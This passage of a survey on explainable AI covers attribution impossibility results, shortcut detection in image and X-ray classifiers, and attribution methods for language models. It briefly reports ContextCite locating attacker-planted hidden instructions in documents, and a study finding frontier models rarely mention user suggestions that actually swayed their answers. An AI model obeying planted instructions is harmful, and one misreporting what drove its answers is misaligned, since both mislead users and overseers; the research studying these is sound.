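The theorem applies when the user can't rule out models that bend between the baseline and the input, as is usually the case with a deep network. It doesn't apply to someone who already knows a lot about the model. If the model is known to be a weighted sum, for example, a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline, so the attribution's sign shows the direction of the response.

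It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. By definition, a non-zero gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change, but that change can be smaller than any the user cares about. For example, the function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use such ripples to make a broader argument. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows this remaining set enough to lower the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. This excludes some perfectly faithful explanations, such as repeating the model's output.

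A gradient is provably uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1. Given some sample points with random labels, take the function in this set that fits them best. We can change it in a tiny area around the input so that it has the reported gradient, without changing its value at any sample point. The functions that match the explanation can therefore fit random labels as well as the full set can. Counterfactuals are also uninformative for differentiable functions, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

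The same methods become informative when the models are simpler. Gradients work if the slopes and curvature are known to be low, counterfactuals work if the score's rate of change is limited, and SHAP and anchors work for shallow trees. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hard to reconcile with the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. That conclusion seems right when a company explains a decision without disclosing how smooth the model is. But the theorem covers all differentiable functions, including many that no training procedure would produce, so it doesn't show that explanations of real networks are always uninformative.

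The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises what it calls "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods whose target isn't perfectly defined. It accepts many of the criticisms but treats them mostly as guidance for research. This is reasonable if the user treats an attribution as a hint. When LIME suggested that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", a developer could delete the word and see whether the prediction changed. The theorem is a bigger problem for a loan applicant who receives the scores but can't rerun the model.

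### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which is still a black-box method. In the one-input example, two queries are enough to distinguish x from x(3 − 2x). Both functions output 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 they output 0.9 and 1.08.

Questions about larger ranges take more computation. To test whether the score exceeds a threshold anywhere in a range of inputs, we can simply draw random points from the range and answer "yes" if any of their scores exceeds the threshold. This test never gives a false "yes", so its specificity is 1. Its sensitivity depends on how much of the range has scores above the threshold.

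To calculate how many queries are needed, suppose that the score can change by at most L when no feature changes by more than one unit, and that its peak is h above the threshold. The score then stays above the threshold as long as every feature is within r = h/L of its value at the peak. If each of p features can vary by w in either direction, these points make up at least (r/w)ᵖ of the range, unless the peak is near an edge. The table shows the number of queries when r is a tenth of w.

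| Features that vary together | Share of the range above the threshold | Queries for a 90% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 230 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 23,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 23 billion |

A peak in a corner of the range can multiply the number of queries needed by up to 2ᵖ, where p is the number of features, because for each feature only half of the interval around the peak lies inside the range. With four features, this is up to 16 times as many queries, or about 370,000.

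Direct querying is therefore practical for a question about one feature but infeasible for a question about every pixel. Background knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If we know that the car detector's score never rises when an input falls, a single query at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), which returns 1.45, is enough to prove that dimming any of the inputs by up to 0.1 can't change the "yes".

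*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) applies direct querying to loans. It scores each feature by the probability that changing it would get the person the desired prediction. Companies often meet their legal duty to explain a refusal by listing the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores, and Cheon and colleagues find that this can give people reasons they can do nothing about. Their method can also identify people for whom no such change would work.

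The car detector can produce the same problem. At (0, 0, 1), a road with no headlights, it scores 0.5 and the decision is "no". With a zero baseline, the road gets an attribution of 0.5 and the headlights get 0. But changing the road can't produce a "yes", whereas changing either headlight to a random value between 0 and 1 would do so half of the time. A baseline of (1, 1, 1) would correctly give the headlights −0.5 each and the road 0, but we have to know the question before choosing that baseline.

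An auditor may also need fewer queries to check a property of a model when each answer comes with an explanation. *XAudit* (2022) finds that the worst-case reduction varies greatly between types of explanation and can be disappointing. In its experiments, however, every type tested substantially reduced the average number of queries.

### Correlated features

Other impossibility results concern features that carry overlapping information. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one score per feature can't represent some very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features. It contrasts this with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as a result about complex models. That contrast is too strong, since the failure above occurred in a network with only two hidden units.

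*Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead. For the car detector, we could give the pair of headlights 1 and the road 0.5, so we don't have to divide the credit between two substitutes. But somebody still has to find the right groups, and a group's score is no better than a single feature's score at showing how the output would respond to a small change.

When two features are highly correlated, such as two nearly identical columns of a table, retraining can also change which one the model mostly relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no single ranking can order every feature, stay the same across such retrained models and be faithful to each of them. The conflict grows with 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features, which is about 5 when ρ is 0.9 and about 50 when it is 0.99. The paper proposes averaging over several models, which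 gives a stable ranking but no longer explains the particular model that made a decision.

A feature can even get credit when it has no statistical relationship with what the model predicts. Suppose one measurement of a scan is the tumour's brightness plus the lamp's, and another is the lamp's brightness alone. A good model subtracts the second from the first. The lamp's brightness is unrelated to the tumour, but the model needs it to correct the first measurement. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*.

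According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all assign importance to suppressors. These scores are correct if the question is which inputs the model uses, but they would mislead a doctor who read them as a list of signs of disease.

### What a limited number of queries can miss

Even checking explanations may require an impractical amount of data. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an outside auditor, such as a charity, that collects the decisions and explanations a company has given to many applicants. Each explanation is a simple rule and a region around the applicant where the rule is supposed to match the model. The auditor wants to estimate how often these rules are wrong.

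To check a rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor would need data on millions of people.

Such tiny regions can be unavoidable. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres of nearly equal size, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region containing at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion.

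These auditors can't choose their own queries. An auditor who could submit any input could test points inside the region directly, and about 1,000 points would usually be enough to estimate the rule's error rate to within three percentage points. The company would have to state the region, which LIME and gradient methods don't normally specify, and the auditor would need a way to generate realistic inputs inside it. The framework doesn't cover Shapley values, which have no clear region.

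An error rate can still hide a rare exception. Suppose we alter the car detector so that its score dips by 1 whenever x₃ is between 0.4 and 0.4001. With both headlights on, the decision in this band would be "no" instead of "yes". If we tested 1,000 random values of x₃, we would have about a 90% chance of missing the band. The attributions at (1, 1, 1) wouldn't reveal it either. SHAP with a zero baseline only switches x₃ between 0 and 1, and along the integrated gradients path, the fall into the dip cancels the rise out of it, so both methods would still give (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). To rule out such a dip, we would need a limit on how sharply the score can change, which no finite number of queries can establish.

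## Do the explanations help people find a network's mistakes?

An explanation can be useful without passing any formal test if it leads somebody to a fault they would otherwise have missed. Most known successes involve *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the grass in photos of cows.

### A horse detector that read the copyright tag

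*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model.

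The network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier often marked a bottom corner of the picture, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in years of using the collection. The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching his trainer's reactions.

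The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs access to a model's internals, but Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing only the pictures. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the deep network's output. Adding the tag to a photograph of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier classify it as a horse. Covering the corner with a grey square would probably have revealed the classifier's reliance on the tag too.

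The editing step is necessary because a heatmap can mark something suspicious that doesn't determine the decision. In the car detector, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, the road gets a third of the credit at (1, 1, 1), but removing it leaves the decision at "yes". But if the only visible headlight is half hidden, as in (0.5, 0, 1), removing the road changes the decision to "no".

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

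Lapuschkin and colleagues first found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large collection. They therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few groups. It shrinks each heatmap of a class to a grid of 20 by 20 values and links it to the heatmaps most like it. If W is a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and D is a diagonal table of how many links each heatmap has, the method studies

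L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually overlap a little, so Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used a rescaled version of L, looked for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, this gave four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and the hurdles at riding competitions.

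The method also found a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. The network only accepts square pictures, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. Replacing the bands with random noise lowered the aeroplane score more than any other change to the padding. Adding sky-blue bands to pictures without aeroplanes tended to raise the score.

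### COVID-19 detectors that read the labels

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis.

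The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first collection, even though their positive and negative training examples came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps with *expected gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, where radiologists look for the disease. They also often marked the letters that show which side of the body is which, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. To test these clues, the researchers edited X-rays and compared each result with the effect of 1,000 random patches of the same size:

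| Edit | Change in the log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Put the side marker from a negative X-ray on a positive one | −5.63 | 0 |
| Put the side marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one | +13.85 | 4 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 |

An increase of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million. But each row describes a single example, so the table shows that the marker could have a huge effect, but not how often it determined a diagnosis.

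*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) found similar problems in three published COVID-19 detectors. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the detectors often focused on bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy areas in the lungs typical of the disease. One such heatmap came from a correct diagnosis with a probability of 0.938, so anyone who checked only the errors would have missed it.

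### Knowing where but not what

These cases suggest that heatmaps show where the evidence is, but seldom what about that place mattered. The heatmaps marked the shoulders in COVID-positive X-rays, but shoulders aren't a sign of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues worked out the reason by comparing the positive and negative X-rays and noticing that the shoulders were higher in the positive ones. Similarly, a car detector's heatmap might mark the road when the network was only responding to a grey area at the bottom of the picture. The heatmap couldn't distinguish these two explanations, but testing the network on a photograph of a car on a grey carpet could.

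Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of an image, so a heatmap can't locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests X-ray collections with classifiers that each look for one possible shortcut. In COVIDx, the collection behind the 500 heatmaps above, image sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative cases. This doesn't prove that the three detectors used these differences.

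Even a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network could use sex to improve its predictions at both.

Altered pictures can show more directly what matters to a network. DeGrave and colleagues trained one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse, with a penalty if converting an X-ray and then converting it back didn't restore the original. The altered X-rays had hazier or clearer lungs, but often also different side markers and image borders. Because these networks learn how the two groups of X-rays differ, not how the detector works, the researchers ran the detector on the altered X-rays, and it reliably changed its answer.

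In text, the distinction between where and what matters less, because a highlighted word usually shows both. Ribeiro and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers with crowd workers who had no expertise in machine learning. The workers compared two classifiers of posts about atheism and Christianity. One was the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting", and its accuracy fell from 94.0% on the usual test to 57.3% on a new collection of websites. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the websites. About 100 workers took part in each version of the experiment. After seeing explanations of a few posts, most chose the classifier that did better on the new websites.

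It helped to choose the posts carefully. Ribeiro and colleagues' *submodular pick* looks for a small set of examples V with the largest value of

c(V) = Σ Iⱼ, summed over the words j that appear in at least one explanation in V

where Iⱼ is higher for words that matter in many explanations. This avoids showing people the same words repeatedly, and it worked better than choosing posts at random.

In a second experiment, crowd workers marked words that the worse classifier shouldn't use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, the classifier did much better on the new websites, which the workers had never seen. The rounds took each line of workers about 11 minutes in total.

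For photographs, location alone can also be enough if the possible causes are in different places. The deep network in the horse study did especially well on pictures of horses jumping hurdles, so it might have been using the hurdles. Its heatmaps marked the horses and the riders' knees instead, which ruled out the hurdles as the main evidence.

### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Heatmaps may also work better when the user already suspects a problem. DeGrave and colleagues suspected shortcuts from the start because there was so little training data for a new disease, according to their university department (Allen School, 2021). Their suspicion was general, and the heatmaps then highlighted specific shortcuts, such as the side markers and the image borders.

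The best-known experiment on this question involves wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions and answered the same questions again:

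| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations, so students didn't need to suspect it beforehand. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Snow is also easy to see and name.

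In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a model's shortcut to somebody who didn't know what it was. They planted artificial shortcuts in training pictures and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tested attributions, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that people can't easily see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also suggested that a model used a shortcut when it didn't.

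*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. It argues that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form people may not notice. The aeroplane padding fits this view, since the evidence was in the heatmaps but the researchers only saw it after a program had grouped the heatmaps.

The horse tag is the clearest evidence that users can find a shortcut they didn't already suspect. Nobody was looking for it, but the heatmaps revealed it because a bright spot in the corner of a horse picture is obviously odd. People therefore seem to need either a specific suspicion or a shortcut that looks out of place. A heatmap that marks a wolf's fur won't surprise anyone, even if the network is responding to how sharp the photograph is.

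Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested a broader kind of understanding in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*: whether people could predict a classifier's answers for new pictures. The 1,150 participants first studied examples of its answers, with or without heatmaps. Some heatmaps helped people notice a biased wolf-and-husky classifier or learn how a network told similar leaves apart. None helped them predict the mistakes of a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This result is discouraging for anyone looking for unknown faults, because real networks seldom have a single obvious bias.

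### Comparing heatmaps with experts

Medical researchers often check whether a heatmap marks the same areas a doctor would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) found that all seven heatmap methods it tested located signs of disease significantly less accurately than radiologists did. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on signs that were small or had complicated shapes.

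A poor match with human markings is a good reason not to use a heatmap as an outline of a tumour. As with the pointing game, though, it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. In DeGrave and colleagues' study, the heatmaps that disagreed with radiologists were the useful ones.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps with recordings of where people looked in chest X-rays and pictures of birds and faces. How well the two agree depends on the measure. For Vision Mamba, a recent type of image network, heatmaps could cover almost the same area as people's gaze but have almost no correlation with how long people looked at each part of it. Agreement doesn't show that the network used the marked areas the way a person would.

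Innani and colleagues recommend that doctors separately assess whether changing the region marked by an explanation changes the prediction (*causal validity*) and whether the explanation helps an expert reach a medically meaningful understanding (*causability*). A hospital should worry when a marked region has high causal validity but low causability, as the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays did.

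### Trusting a wrong answer

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a mistake. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME showed that it had relied on the fretboard. They considered this explanation a benefit because it showed that the error was reasonable and so increased trust in the classifier. That trust may be justified for the classifier as a whole, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular answer is correct.

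In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the predictions were wrong, and the explanations weren't distinctive enough for them to reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

A randomised study of clinicians found little protection from heatmaps either. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. Some then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from deliberately biased ones, while others saw the same predictions with heatmaps:

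| Help given | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

In this study, the heatmaps didn't worsen the harm from biased predictions or significantly reduce it. The study is a more realistic test than the horse and COVID-19 investigations, because a clinician with one patient and one heatmap usually can't compare many pictures and edit them to check a suspicion, as the researchers in those investigations could.

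Medical experts disagree about how much explanations should count in approving these systems. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated reliable reference diagnoses, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based tests, but explainability only as recommended. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanations often give false hope when doctors use them for decisions about individual patients. Innani and colleagues think explanations aren't always required but can help to build trust, especially for new systems and high-stakes decisions. The evidence on biased predictions suggests caution, because trust is only useful if people withdraw it when the system is wrong.

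## How do the methods work on language models?

A large language model reads a prompt and writes a reply one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The methods from the earlier sections still apply, but the output is a text instead of a score. The features are words, sentences or documents, which, unlike pixels, can be removed but not slightly dimmed. Many of the most capable models are available only through an interface that charges for every query, so a method like RISE, which can need 8,000 queries per explanation, becomes expensive.

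### Turning a reply into a number

An attribution method needs a number to explain. The usual choice is the log-probability of the reply that the model originally gave. For a reply R made up of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, this is

log p(R | prompt) = Σ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

We remove part of the prompt, keep the reply fixed and calculate how likely the model is now to write it. This takes one pass through the network, because the model doesn't have to generate anything new. If an interface doesn't return probabilities, we can let the model write a new reply and measure how similar it is to the original. Similarity is a cruder measure, since "It closes at six" and "It closes at seven" look nearly the same.

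Suppose someone asks a model when a museum closes today, and the prompt includes three sentences:

1. The museum closes at six on Fridays.
2. On Fridays, the museum shuts its doors at six.
3. Today is Friday.

The model answers "six". The table shows how the probability of this answer might change when we remove sentences:

| Removed | Probability of "six" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
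| Nothing | 0.88 | 0 |
| First sentence | 0.88 | 0 |
| Second sentence | 0.88 | 0 |
| Third sentence | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| First and second | 0.12 | 2.00 |

*Leave-one-out* removes one sentence at a time and gives the sentences scores of 0, 0 and 0.19. The two sentences that contain the answer score 0 because each can replace the other, as with the car detector's headlights.

Deleting a sentence usually leaves an ordinary text, so it is less likely to confuse the model than covering part of a photograph with a grey square. Deleting single words is riskier. For example, removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" reverses the sentence's meaning.

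### Tracing a reply to its sources

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind LIME to prompts. It repeatedly keeps or removes each sentence at random, with equal probability, and records the probability that the model gives the original reply. It then converts these probabilities to log-odds and fits a weighted sum to them, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

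In the museum example, the log-odds are −3 with no sentences, rise by 4 if at least one of the first two is present, and rise by 1 if the third is. If all eight combinations count equally and we leave out the penalty, the best-fitting weighted sum is

−2 + 2a + 2b + c

where a, b and c are 1 if the first, second and third sentences are present and 0 if not. The first two sentences now get the most credit. The sum is still wrong by 1 on every combination, and predicts 3 instead of 2 for the full prompt.

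ContextCite needs few queries because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 queries were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Each altered prompt contains about half of the text, so the model processes roughly as much text as in 16 full prompts, while leave-one-out would require 98 nearly full prompts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers by two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of each statement fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 queries, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning. It also beat a ranking based on *attention*, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.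 Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

An ordinary citation points to a source that supports a statement, while ContextCite looks for the source that caused the model to make it. If a model makes a false claim because it misread a sentence, no source supports the claim, but ContextCite can still find the misread sentence. It can also find hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. In tests of two kinds of attack, the planted text got the highest score more than 95% of the time. Such tests favour the method, because a successful attack makes the reply depend heavily on one passage.

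### Interactions among hundreds of words

A weighted sum can't represent the overlap between the museum sentences. Scoring every group of inputs would solve this, but a text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important groups without testing them all. They write the output as

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

where S is the set of inputs that are present, T runs over every possible group of inputs, and |S ∩ T| is the number of inputs in T that are present. F(T) is the *Fourier coefficient* of group T.

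The museum example has five non-zero coefficients: 0.5 for the empty group, −1 for each of the first two sentences, −0.5 for the third, and −1 for the first two as a pair. Dropping the pair gives the weighted sum above, which is why that sum is always off by 1. The sum accounts for 69% of the variation in the log-odds across the eight combinations, and adding the pair raises this to 100%. Kang and colleagues use this percentage, estimated on random masks, to measure faithfulness.

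SPEX relies on most coefficients being close to zero. It chooses masks that let it calculate sums of many coefficients, and each sum usually contains no more than one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies the inputs in its group. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify these inputs despite small disturbances in the output.

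SPEX reproduced the outputs of small language models up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score inputs separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the top-ranked group of three sentences was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Kang and colleagues also examined a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They changed the trolley problem, an ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Using SPEX, they found that these two words pushed the model towards the wrong answer in combination with "pulling" and "lever". This is consistent with the model repeating the answer to the original puzzle,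 although one example can't establish that.

The main drawback is the number of queries, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put at about 20,000 for 100 inputs. They noticed that when a large group of inputs matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains a set of trees to imitate the model's responses to random masks, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

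| Method | Queries for a prompt with 100 parts | Finds interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100 | No |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | No |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Yes |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 | Yes |

The last row follows from the settings that Butler and colleagues tested, which use 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for n inputs. Long texts therefore still take many queries, between 9,000 and 37,000 for a 512-word film review. Across four tasks, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum.

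The assumption about subgroups holds in the museum example, where the first two sentences matter both separately and as a pair. It would fail for a model that answered "yes" when exactly one of two words was present. Apart from the constant, only the pair would have a non-zero coefficient, so neither word alone would help the trees find the pair.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

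Even ContextCite can't run as designed on some interfaces, because they don't return all the log-probabilities it needs. According to *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-5 and Claude families don't give users any. Other interfaces return them only for the most likely next tokens. One workaround is to study an open model and assume the closed one works similarly. Chlenski and colleagues tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

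Their main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a passage of text. For each question, they calculated the log-odds of "true" by subtracting the log-probability of "false" from that of "true". They then deleted each of the 27,516 sentences in turn and recorded the change in the log-odds as that sentence's attribution. For each of the 55 pairs of models, they calculated the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers perfectly predict the other's and 0 if they are unrelated.

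Median agreement between models was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168. Models that give the same answer can therefore depend on different parts of the prompt.

Chance variation doesn't explain the gap. Repeated runs of the same models put the highest achievable agreement on attributions at 0.913 or more for every pair. But the figure for answers is inflated, because two models that both separate true statements from false ones will have correlated scores even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. Splitting the questions by their correct answer shows how much this matters:

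| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The most reliable conclusion is therefore that an agreement of about 0.45 on attributions is too low for one model's explanation to replace another's without a check. The conclusion that models agree more on answers than on attributions is less reliable, since that order can reverse.

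Access to the open model's internals didn't solve the problem. Average attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median agreement of 0.904, but they predicted almost nothing about another model's attributions (0.002), partly because attention has no sign and so can't show whether a sentence counts for or against an answer. When Chlenski and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, the figure rose to 0.199. A better internal measure was how far deleting a sentence moved the open model's last layer. For sentences in the passage, this distance accounted for 0.425 of the variation in the size of another model's attributions.

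These results concern simple ways of combining attention, such as averaging it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how much weight to give each attention head (a unit of the model that computes attention) so that the combination predicts the effects of removing text.

Open models predict what matters to a closed model better on some questions than on others. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. They ranked the questions by how strongly a single sentence supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, the same sentence mattered most to both models 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o 63% of the time in the top third, so some of this agreement is easy to achieve.

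The method is least helpful for explaining mistakes. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the most important sentence was the same for both only 40% to 49% of the time, even in the top third. Someone investigating an error is therefore likely to get a misleading answer from an open model that doesn't make the same error.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also generate, in one query, an explanation of its own answer that anyone can read. But the explanation is itself generated text, and it isn't guaranteed to match what the answer depended on. Checking it requires measuring that dependence separately.

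In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for questions where the user suggests an answer. If a model gave the suggested answer, they asked the question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the same answer appeared at most once, and as not influential if it appeared at least three times. They then checked whether the model mentioned the suggestion in its final statement of what it had relied on.

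Each model's score is the average of two rates: how often it mentioned suggestions that were influential, and how often it left out those that weren't. A model that always or never mentions the suggestion scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them mentioned only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini mentioned 71% of them, but it also mentioned 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

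Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller open models on the models' own responses, after replacing only the final statement in each response with the result of the removal test. The models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When one model was instead trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, accuracy rose to 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final statement.

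The improvement depends on what the training covers. A model trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting the influence of search results and other tool outputs, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Even after training on four types of information, models barely improved at reporting the influence of notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer adds before the user's message.

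The removal test is also imperfect, because it shows whether the answer needed a piece of information, not whether the model used it. In the museum example, a truthful explanation that the model used the first sentence would fail the test, because removing that sentence doesn't change the answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it.

Other recent work is more favourable to self-reports. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) finds that a model's explanations help both people and other language models predict its answers to altered questions, though the benefit depends on how the researchers alter the questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also argues that self-explanations help predict behaviour, but documents some that are highly misleading. These findings are compatible with the poor results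 above, because an explanation can omit the hint that determined one answer and still help someone predict other answers by conveying the model's general approach.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that self-explanations come from real introspection, but considers existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for them. One problem is that language models are sensitive to wording, so an answer may change because the prompt looks different rather than because a reason was removed. Zhou and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by repeating questions, but this doesn't solve the wording problem.

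A self-report is easiest to check when it makes a definite prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks a model for the smallest edit to its input that would change its answer, then gives the model the edited input to check whether the answer changes. This produces a counterfactual explanation without a search over possible edits.

### When the reasoning becomes part of the input

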